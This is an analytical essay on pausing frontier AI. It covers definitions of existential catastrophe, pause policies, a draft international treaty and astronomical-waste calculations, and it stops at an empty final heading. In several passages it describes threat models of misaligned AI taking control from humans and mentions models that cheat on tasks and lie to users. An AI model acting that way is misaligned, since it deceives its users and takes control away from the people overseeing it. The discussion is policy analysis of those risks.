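# Pausing or slowing frontier AI when catastrophe means extinction and when it means lost potential

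## What a pause is, and two meanings of catastrophe

A pause on frontier AI is a halt to training or deploying AI models stronger than those that already exist, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Supporters want time for safety research and for governments to prepare. Critics point to what people would lose in the meantime and to the chance that a temporary halt might never end. Both groups argue from the need to avoid catastrophe, but they disagree partly because they define it differently. Some mean human extinction, while others mean any permanent loss of most of the value the future could have held, which could happen without anyone dying.

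Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their developers did not intend permanently take control from humans. This can happen without malice if developers train a system towards one goal, the training instils a somewhat different one, and the difference does little harm until the system is powerful enough to act on it against human opposition. An event can meet this definition of takeover regardless of how many people die.

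### Extinction, or the loss of a future

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Extinction is the only outcome from AI mentioned in the sentence, though the signatories were not defining catastrophe and may fear other outcomes too. Under the extinction definition, an event is a catastrophe if and only if it ends the human species. An advantage of this definition is that it needs no theory of what makes a future good.

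It also has faults, which the philosopher Greaves (2023) sets out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so what matters is premature extinction. The definition also shouldn't depend on biological species, since it would be no cause for mourning if our descendants evolved into a different one. Greaves therefore tries "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Under that definition, the replacement of humans by sentient machines would no longer count as extinction, which is surely not how most readers of the 2023 statement understood the term.

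Even the repaired version leaves out outcomes that worry researchers about as much as the ones it includes. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that uses technology to rule the world permanently, and climate change so extreme that it greatly and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

The forgone-potential definition includes these. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the concept, wrote in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) that an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".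 Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia would also destroy it. In each case, Ord writes, losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

The definition requires the loss of potential to be permanent. A civilisation that wastes a thousand years and then recovers has kept its potential, and so has one that halts AI for a thousand years but can still resume. This requirement makes the definition hard to apply while events are under way. Greaves observes that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain it was permanent, and so could not be certain it was a catastrophe, if the word refers to value actually lost. She then considers definitions based on expected value, which weight each outcome by its probability. A ban on AI raises the same difficulty,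 because when governments sign it, people can assess only the chance that it will never end.

### Bostrom's four classes, and where a ban falls

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom sorts existential catastrophes into four classes according to what happens to technological maturity. He uses that term for capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A catastrophe in any of the four classes could involve AI.

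| Class | What happens | A possible AI version | Do humans die out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity ends before technological maturity | Someone uses AI to design a pathogen that kills everyone | Yes |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A worldwide ban on advanced AI never ends | No |
| Flawed realisation | Civilisation reaches maturity in a dismal form that nobody can repair | Misaligned systems take control and use the world's resources for worthless ends | Perhaps |
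| Subsequent ruination | Civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects, then ruins them for good | Superintelligence goes well at first, and a later war or coup ends in permanent tyranny | Perhaps |

Under the extinction definition, a permanent ban is not a catastrophe, because the species continues. Placing the same ban in the second row of the table, as something as grave as extinction, requires three further claims: that the ban really is permanent, that humanity cannot reach technological maturity without advanced AI, and that most of the future's value comes after maturity.

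The claim about maturity is plausible but unsettled. A ban on AI would still allow work on rockets and medicine, and human scientists might get a long way in a million years. But Bostrom's threshold for maturity is close to the feasible maximum, and if superintelligence is feasible, a civilisation without it would probably fall well short of that threshold wherever progress depends on hard thinking.

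The claim about value depends on the scale of the possible future. Ord writes that the Earth could remain habitable for hundreds of millions more years, and that humanity could last trillions of years and reach billions of worlds if it settles space. If value grows in proportion to worlds and years, even a pleasant future confined to Earth would hold less than a billionth of the value possible. Someone who thinks value levels off once a civilisation is just, healthy and long-lived would find the loss far smaller, perhaps too small to call a catastrophe.

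Critics have attacked this part of the definition. According to *Democratising Risk*, the founding approach to the study of existential risk is based on transhumanism (the hope of better, posthuman ways of living), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare) and strong longtermism (the view that our overriding duty is to the far future). The criticism has force against the claim that a world without advanced AI would be a catastrophe, because that claim needs some such view of what is valuable. It has much less force when the catastrophe is permanent tyranny, since Greaves notes that even people who doubt that extinction would be enormously bad are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as one.

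The opposite mismatch arises when a takeover leaves people alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers it "far from certain that all humans would die" if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence. Such a system might keep the human population fed and healthy on Earth, give it no say in anything important, and use the rest of the reachable universe for its own ends. Humanity would survive, and daily life might even improve, but humans would permanently lose control of almost all of their future. This outcome isn't a catastrophe under the extinction definition, but it may be nearly as bad as extinction under the forgone-potential definition. Bostrom's term for it is a flawed realisation.

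The verdict is only "may be" because it also depends on what the system does with the universe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* collects passages in which Ord extends "humanity" to any new moral agents we give rise to and Bostrom uses the word for Earth-originating intelligent life in general. Under these definitions, a takeover that killed every human but left a thriving machine civilisation would not belong in the top row of the table, and how bad it was would depend on whether the machines' future had any worth.

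The broader definition therefore strengthens the case on both sides. Opponents of a pause can cite the risk of a permanent ban, while supporters can cite the risk of any AI takeover that humanity would survive. Which side gains more depends on how likely these outcomes are.

### Whose interests count

A separate choice is whose interests to count. Suppose everyone now alive could either live another 41 healthy years, with no child ever born again, or live another 40 equally healthy years, with humanity continuing for a million years afterwards. On a person-affecting view, as the term is used in this debate, only the interests of people who already exist count, so the childless future is better by one year for each of them. On an impersonal view, the interests of everyone who might exist later also count, including people whose existence depends on our choices, so the longer future is far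 better. The example is artificial, since most people want children and a lasting world. Bostrom acknowledges that existing people may care about future generations, but he leaves such wishes out of his narrow calculation of self-interest.

The choice between an impersonal and a person-affecting view is separate from the choice of definition, though writers tend to pair them in familiar ways. Ord pairs forgone potential with concern for the trillions of people to come. Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view and uses "doom" for human extinction, or more generally for the expected share of the population that dies when superintelligence arrives. Other combinations are possible. Someone with an impersonal view can reserve the word "catastrophe" for extinction, because it removes every later generation, and regard a permanent ban as a serious disappointment of another kind. Someone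 with a person-affecting view can hold that a permanent ban deprives people now alive of most of the value their futures could have had, if advanced AI would have given them much longer and better lives. Greaves points out that extinction itself is also hard to judge on a person-affecting view, because the deaths of those alive are plainly bad for them, but the absence of later generations harms nobody who exists.

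### Policies that go by the name of a pause

The policies differ in who acts, what ends the halt and what can go wrong. Bostrom looks most favorably on a pause by a single leading developer. If one company is ahead of its rivals when superintelligence first becomes possible, it could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no regulator, and the halt ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Bostrom estimates that the current leader is only a few months ahead, so the halt would also be short.

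A national moratorium can last longer, because it ends when a government lifts it. An exemption for national security would push the work from civilian laboratories into military ones, where outsiders see less of it. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to become permanent if officials adopt it on technical grounds than if it grows out of a mass movement against the idea of superintelligence.

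A conditional halt lets developers proceed once they have met set safety standards. In theory this is better than a flat prohibition, because the halt lasts only as long as the danger. But Bostrom warns that regulators may struggle to write sensible criteria precisely enough, and that a standard no system could meet would amount to a permanent ban.

A verified international ban covers every country that signs, with inspections to catch cheating. If it has no military exemption, it avoids some of the dangers of a national moratorium. It also carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because it would leave nowhere for development to continue. Bostrom adds that the enforcement apparatus could drift towards global totalitarianism, which counts as a catastrophe under the forgone-potential definition. If enforcement is loose, the work continues in secret programmes and in the least cooperative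 states. A more modest agreement might have the United States and China suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle.

A speed limit, or pacing, uses rules or agreements to slow frontier progress without stopping it. Some AI companies now propose something close to this. Other measures have a similar effect without being intended to. Bostrom's examples are restrictions on chip exports, taxes on data centres and employment laws that make layoffs harder.

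### Six quantities

Whether any of these policies is worth adopting depends on six quantities. One is how much the pause lowers the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI. This depends on what people do with the time, and on whether danger builds up with each year at a given level of capability (a state hazard) or comes with each advance to a higher level (a step hazard). If catastrophe means extinction, only takeovers that kill everyone count.

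That has to be weighed against the deaths, during a pause, of people whom advanced AI would have saved. On a person-affecting view, these deaths outweigh the other harms of a pause. On an impersonal view they matter much less, and by the astronomical waste argument, even a long delay loses little value compared with what would be gained by slightly reducing the risk of losing the whole future.

The speed of any later catch-up matters because chips and algorithms can keep improving during a halt. Developers who resumed with these accumulated improvements (an overhang) might advance so abruptly that they lost some of the safety gained from the pause. Shifts in relative power matter because a halt that binds only careful developers changes who leads when superintelligence arrives.

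Permanence risk is the chance that a pause meant to be temporary ends in humanity never building advanced AI. The definition of catastrophe affects the importance of this risk more than that of any other quantity. If catastrophe means extinction, permanence risk adds nothing to the risk of catastrophe unless the halt leaves humanity more exposed to other causes of extinction. If catastrophe means lost potential, and most of the future's value requires advanced AI, each percentage point of permanence risk is about as bad as a percentage point of extinction risk.

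The last quantity is the quality of surviving futures, those in which humanity avoids both extinction and misaligned takeover. A slower transition might leave more time to settle who holds power and what they value, or it might hand the decision to worse people. Small changes in quality can outweigh large changes in the odds of survival. On one set of numbers in Forethought's *Better Futures*, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, and a surviving future would be only a tenth as good as it could be. Raising the chance of survival to 100 per cent would add two points of expected value on a scale of 100. Leaving that chance at 80 per cent and raising the quality of surviving futures to a fifth would add eight.

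## The case for stopping until superintelligence can be built safely

The people who want the longest halt think that building superintelligence soon would almost certainly end in disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, made this case for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", they write in a passage that Lawfare quotes, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

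### Three premises

The argument starts from the premise that present methods don't let anyone specify an AI system's goals. Engineers choose a training process, and that process sets the hundreds of billions of numbers (weights) that determine how the model behaves. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give a system a particular goal, or be sure how it would act in situations unlike its training. As evidence, the paper notes that models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Scher and all three co-authors work at MIRI, as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

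The next premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. It might do so deliberately, to stop humans from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't depend on human survival. Scher and colleagues are more cautious than the book, writing only that a takeover would "plausibly" lead to extinction. Doubts about whether everyone would die weaken the case a lot if catastrophe means extinction, but only a little if it means lost potential, because that definition can also include a takeover that people survive.

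Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is no second attempt, because nobody would be left to learn from a failed superintelligence. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, compares AI researchers to alchemists, who reliably fooled themselves into thinking they could turn lead into gold. The alchemists' mistakes didn't wipe out humanity, so chemists could eventually learn from them.

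This last premise makes doom nearly certain. Engineers have often understood their machines poorly at first and made them safe after many accidents. If AI developers could do the same with superintelligence, their ignorance about its goals would cause harm, but they could correct it. The conclusion is almost certain only if all three premises are. Someone who gives each premise 90 per cent, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of doom at about 73 per cent.

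The main objection is that developers can practise on weaker systems, studying how they go wrong and then using the better-behaved ones to do much of the research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Anthropic has made such automated research a focus of its alignment work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that humans couldn't check whether its solution was safe. Scher and colleagues add that the hardest problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

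This is a good reply to anyone confident that automated alignment research will work, but it doesn't show that the research will almost certainly fail. People can often check a solution they couldn't have found themselves, and a system might be able to help with part of the problem without being able to seize power. Scher and colleagues concede that the approach "might work" if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious than they are today. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that some of the book's premises "aren't fully explained". A more sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, thinks the book's thesis is probably true, and that this is reason enough not to build superintelligence under present conditions.

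Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, because regulators in fields such as nuclear power impose strict rules for far smaller risks. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents to that question gave a lower figure. A 10 per cent risk would still be far higher than governments tolerate elsewhere, but at that level the case for a long halt depends much more on what would be lost by halting.

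### The draft treaty, step by step

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a full draft of the treaty they think is needed. The United States and China have to join first. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under the draft, the two countries form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. They use security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions to bring in nearly every other country. A technical body runs the inspections and proposes changes to the detailed rules.

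The limits on training are set in FLOP (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps in a training run. Governments would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while anyone could do smaller runs freely. The ceiling was already below the frontier in 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3. People could keep using existing models but couldn't train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

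Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would soon make a limit on computation useless. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Someone could then train it in about a week on 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft.

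The research ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across scattered chips, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The small number of researchers could make this easier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 in total.

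Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Chip factories could keep running, though the Council could cap their output to prevent a stockpile that would allow a sudden jump later. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 H100s would be fairly easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

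The weakest part of the plan may be the inspection of suspected secret sites. Under the draft, any member could request an inspection, but the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The draft requires members to offer whistleblowers asylum.

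Enforcement would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage another country's AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even if that country had never signed the treaty. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an operation as an act of aggression if it met the treaty's conditions. Scher and colleagues want to state this openly because a clear threat deters better. The threat might deter a small state, but a strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war that is itself an existential risk.

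### How long, and what would end it

The treaty would have no end date. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt might have to last decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems and experts agree that their methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to resume AI development.

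These conditions are hard to reconcile with the claim that there is no second attempt. If the worst failures appear only in systems too powerful to recover from, success with weaker systems is little evidence that superintelligence would be safe. The treaty would keep nearly all systems weak, so at some point governments would have to trust a theory or accept some risk. The veto also adds to permanence risk, because either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other was ready to end it.

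Scher and colleagues are less absolute than the book's title. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but might not be enough. They give no probabilities for this or a longer pause, so it's unclear how much of the benefit they expect in the first five years. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and governments could agree to end the halt early if alignment turned out to be easier. Even if alignment were solved quickly, they think governments would want at least several years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and concentrated power.

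Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that stopping would deprive the world of useful AI, end the United States' lead, and give governments surveillance powers they could abuse. But they think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. As of mid-2025, they didn't think either the United States or China was worried enough to sign, so they outline a gradual route that starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

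### The October 2025 statement

A month before the draft treaty, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, released a much shorter proposal. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 prominent people had signed by its release on 22 October, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

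The statement has no limits on computation and no plan for enforcement. It would let a company train a stronger model today, as long as the model fell short of superintelligence. Under the draft treaty, governments would stop development much earlier, because nobody can reliably predict which training run would produce a dangerous system. But the statement is stricter in one way, because the public could refuse permission even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

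Its brevity also lets people with different aims sign it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of their comments. Yoshua Bengio talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal isn't a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". But the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", which sounds more like opposition in principle.

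A poll released with the statement found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took the second figure to mean that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that claim, because people who didn't back the status quo may have had other reasons or no opinion. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence of support for the statement.

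### What advocates would do with the time

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to postpone superintelligence, not give it up for ever. In *Resources for Chapter 13* they call for a global ban on advanced AI development "for a long period of time", and in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* they describe alignment as "likely solvable in principle". They want researchers to use the halt to learn how to build a superintelligence deliberately, with goals they understand, instead of growing one. The word "premature" in the draft treaty's title also suggests that the ban isn't meant to be permanent.

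Many leading advocates are willing to build superintelligence later, which suggests that they could accept the forgone-potential definition, although they usually argue in terms of extinction. Their willingness isn't proof, since they may simply doubt that any ban could last. But it means that their dispute with critics of a long halt is largely about probabilities. If building superintelligence now would almost certainly destroy the future, a halt would be worth it even with a sizeable chance of becoming permanent. If the risk is 10 per cent and a halt would only halve it, a much smaller chance of permanence could outweigh the benefit. Supporters of a halt can also appeal to the astronomical waste argument, which holds that a delay of a few decades would reduce the value of the long-term future very little.

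Yudkowsky and Soares favour using the time to make some humans more intelligent. The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, reports that Yudkowsky sees this as a way out, perhaps the main one, once governments have delayed AI. Enhanced people couldn't compete with a superintelligence, but they might solve alignment before anyone built one. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that researchers a step or two beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They also think such people would be safer to trust than AI systems, because enhanced people would have the same basic motivations as other humans.

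The methods under discussion include selecting or editing embryos, editing genes in adult brains, and connecting brains to computers. A child born from an enhanced embryo would need at least two decades to become a researcher, so that method would help little in a five-year pause. Editing adult brains could be quicker if it worked. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and that the plan can't succeed during a race between AI companies. They call its prospects very uncertain and recommend that humanity explore several other approaches that don't rely on AI. They accept that people might reasonably fear that the enhanced group would seize power, and suggest reducing that risk by enhancing people gradually, choosing visibly altruistic candidates and designing institutions carefully.

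tsvibt defends enhancement with a reversal test, which asks whether a change in the opposite direction would be better. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce existential risk, the argument goes, and the present level is unlikely to be the best one, so raising it would probably help. But less intelligent researchers would presumably take longer to build superintelligence, which could reduce the risk. The argument is stronger when a treaty already prevents clever people from working on more powerful AI.

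Enhancing human intelligence could be useful even if alignment remained unsolved. Yudkowsky and Soares think smarter people would be better at designing treaties and institutions, and would speed up science and medicine enough to weaken the case for rushing to build superhuman AI. Many of those benefits would come too late for people who are already old or ill.

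## The case that delay costs the long-term future almost nothing

The astronomical waste argument comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He begins with reasons to think that delay would lose an enormous amount of value.

### From lives lost per second to ten million years

A technologically mature civilisation could use the matter and energy of stars that now support nobody to sustain people with good lives, and Bostrom estimates how many such lives each century of delay forgoes. He considers the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy and has roughly 10¹³ stars. Computers built around a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, while a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could therefore run about 10²⁵ simulated human minds at a time, and the whole supercluster about 10³⁸. If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives,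 or about 10²⁹ per second.

Readers who doubt that simulated minds could have lives worth counting can use Bostrom's more conservative estimate. If an average star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forgo more than ten trillion lives. The argument doesn't depend on the exact figures, as long as they are huge and the lives would be worth living.

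Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly, because an existential catastrophe would forgo all the lives that space settlement could make possible, whereas a delay would forgo only the earliest. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any realistic policy would delay the start of settlement by years or decades. He concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

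Suppose a mature civilisation could last a billion years and produce the same value in each of them. Starting a year late would lose one part in a billion of that value, so it would take a delay of 10 million years to lose 1 per cent. How much delay a gain in safety justifies also depends a little on humanity's chance of survival, since delay loses value only if humanity survives. If that chance is 80 per cent, raising it to 81 per cent would justify waiting about 12 million years. A ten-year pause would break even if it raised the chance by less than one part in a hundred million.

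All this requires a theory of value in which a life counts equally no matter when someone lives it or how many other people exist. Bostrom points out that such a theory could include relationships, character or beauty as well as happiness.

### How much slips out of reach each year

Later work gives a firmer estimate of the yearly loss, roughly one part in five billion. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies eventually recede too fast for anything sent from Earth to reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could still affect has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, of which about three pass out of reach each year. This boundary is standard cosmology, and the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) gives the same redshift for it as Ord, about 1.8 (redshift measures how much expansion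 has stretched a galaxy's light).

| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Chance of survival needed to break even, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.0000002% | 80.0000002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 80.02% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 80.2% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 81.6% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 100% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | Impossible |

The losses for delays of a million years or more come from Ord. The ten-year row and the last column follow by arithmetic, if value is proportional to the number of galaxies people reach. The percentages hardly change for spacecraft speeds from 2 to 100 per cent of the speed of light.

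Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* that the proportion is what matters, and that a loss of one part in five billion is very easy to make up. A year's delay would offset this loss if it increased either spacecraft speed or humanity's chance of surviving until launch by the same fraction.

The energy lost from unused stars may matter even less. Stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light, so a civilisation that could extract energy from the rest would lose little. Ord suggests dropping matter into black holes, which turns 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass into light as it falls in. He also discusses a proposal to gather resources early but delay most computing for hundreds of billions of years, until the universe is colder and each operation needs less energy. Other researchers have questioned the benefit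 of waiting that long.

These estimates assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists haven't settled whether it does. If expansion stopped accelerating for good, the boundary would disappear and delay would put no galaxy permanently out of reach. If dark energy grew denser instead, the future would be different enough to require a new analysis.

### A pause that ends and a pause that doesn't

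People now use the phrase "astronomical waste" for two losses of very different sizes. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers usually mean the loss from never expanding into space, although Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss from expanding late. Delaying expansion by one year would lose about a billionth as much as never expanding.

Suppose a pause would raise the chance that humanity's long-term future survives from 80 to 85 per cent, and that misaligned AI would not create comparable value of its own. On Ord's figures, a pause that was certain to end would then be worth having even if it lasted 300 million years. The delay from a 50-year pause would cancel less than a millionth of its benefit.

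Suppose a pause would raise the chance of a surviving future from 80 to 85 per cent but might never end, and that humanity can't realise most of its potential without advanced AI. A 6 per cent chance that the pause never ends would cancel the whole benefit, because 94 per cent of 85 is about 80. More generally, a pause that raises the chance of a surviving future from *p* to *p* + *s* is worthwhile only if the chance that it never ends is below *s*/(*p* + *s*).

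Under the forgone-potential definition with impersonal values, a temporary delay loses almost nothing, but a permanent one is close to the worst possible outcome. A 50-year halt with a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent would be better than a five-year halt with a 3 per cent chance, if both improved safety equally. Length matters indirectly, since a longer halt might be harder to lift, but that depends on politics and institutions rather than the size of the universe.

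### Whether delay also postpones the end

A year of delay doesn't always remove a year from the usable future. The calculations so far imply that it does because they assume a fixed deadline. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines all progress, from technology to moral norms, happening a year earlier. He finds that this could be good or bad, depending on what eventually ends humanity. His *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* sets out the mathematics, which also covers delays.

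Suppose humanity now produces one unit of value a year and will later produce ten a year until it ends. If the end comes on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, a year's delay adds a year worth one unit and removes a year worth ten, for a net loss of nine. But if humanity ends a set time after some discovery, delaying the discovery by a year also postpones the end by a year. Humanity then gains a year worth one unit and keeps all the later ones. In Ord's formulas, where *v* is the value produced per year, a delay of *d* years loses (*v*_end − *v*_now) × *d* in the first case and gains *v*_now × *d* in the second.

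With these numbers, gains and losses balance if there is a 10 per cent chance that the deadline is fixed. The better the later years, the smaller that chance needs to be for delay to be a loss on average. If the alternative to present-day Earth is billions of inhabited galaxies, even a very small chance of a fixed deadline makes delay a loss on average. Ord takes no position on whether speeding up all progress is good or bad, and his argument doesn't show that delay loses nothing.

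A year's delay is a small loss compared with extinction, even if humanity's end date is fixed. The loss from delay doesn't grow with the length of humanity's future, but the benefit of preventing extinction does. Ord estimates that, for a species with a million years ahead of it, advancing progress by a year is worth roughly as much as raising the chance of near-term survival by one in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve.

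Superintelligence might kill everyone soon after it arrives. In that case, postponing it gives people extra years and takes nothing from later generations, who would never have existed. If it goes well instead, the stars and the expansion of space determine when the future ends, so delay loses only a tiny fraction of it.

A pause on AI also differs from the uniform delay in the model. If alignment research stopped along with everything else, humanity would face the same danger later and be no better prepared. Any benefit from a pause must come from what Ord calls differential progress, in which some fields advance relative to others. A pause during which safety researchers learn nothing and governments do nothing would do the long-term future very little harm or good.

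### Danger during the wait

Humanity could go extinct from another cause during a pause. Ord infers from the fossil record that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, so a ten-year pause would add at most about 0.01 percentage points of natural risk. That could still be 50,000 times the share of galaxies lost over the same decade. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics probably pose a greater danger than natural causes. If existential risk from sources other than AI were 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause would add about one percentage point.

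The 10-million-year figure therefore describes how long a delay would cancel out the benefit of a given reduction in risk, and isn't a proposal to wait that long. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and at that rate of extinction humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10 million.

Supporters of a pause can reply that waiting adds these risks only if advanced AI would have removed them. Superintelligence might prevent pandemics, but it might also make weapons easier to build. If it left the yearly risk of nuclear war unchanged, humanity would face that risk with or without a pause. People could also use the pause to improve their defences. Even so, the objection means that a ten-year pause may have to reduce AI risk by a percentage point to be worthwhile, rather than by less than one part in a hundred million.

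The argument also assumes a very long future, which requires existential risk to fall eventually to a very low level. If the risk stayed at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, humanity could expect only about another thousand years, and a year's delay would lose around a thousandth of the remaining value. Ord gives one reason to expect the risk to fall: a civilisation spread across many stars could survive disasters that destroyed some of its settlements. But he adds that war or ideological conflict could spread between settlements while they remained in contact.

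### Discounting the future

Economists usually give less weight to benefits the later they arrive, and even a low discount rate greatly shortens the delay that a cut in risk can justify. At 1 per cent a year, delaying the whole future by one year removes about 1 per cent of its present value, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies roughly one year of delay instead of 10 million. At 0.1 per cent, it justifies about ten years. Bostrom writes that his conclusion could survive some discounting. That may be true of his claim that the potential loss is enormous, but his 10-million-year figure doesn't hold at any discount rate economists normally use.

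Much therefore depends on the reason for discounting. Ord accepts discounting money, because people can invest it and because an extra dollar does less for someone richer. He also accepts that a benefit should count for less if humanity may not be around to receive it, though he prefers to model that risk directly. But he rejects giving less weight to welfare simply because it comes later. In experiments, people choosing between benefits to others are roughly indifferent to when those benefits arrive.

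It seems right not to discount welfare merely because it comes later, since an illness in the year 3000 hurts as much as the same illness today. But that leaves open whether people have stronger duties to their contemporaries than to strangers in the distant future. Someone who thinks they do can reject the exchange rate without discounting future welfare.

### Can anyone predict the effect?

Pausing AI would change countless later events, including which people are born and which wars they fight. Ord agrees that any large intervention would probably have such chaotic effects, but he sets them aside because only a systematic change in the expected quality or length of the future could support a policy. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be such a change. Ord observes that a catastrophe could happen in our time and would rule out recovery, but that people could act together to prevent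 it. A forecaster would need to judge whether it will happen in the next few decades, without predicting the next billion years.

This is a good reason to care about existential risk, but not yet a reason to pause. Bostrom writes that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual space settlement, this outweighs their effect on its timing. The same is true of a pause that slightly increases the risk, perhaps by giving the lead to a less careful developer. Nobody can distinguish a reduction in risk of one in a hundred million from an increase of the same size. Supporters of a pause need evidence of an effect large enough that they can be confident it reduces the risk.

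### Tiny chances of vast value

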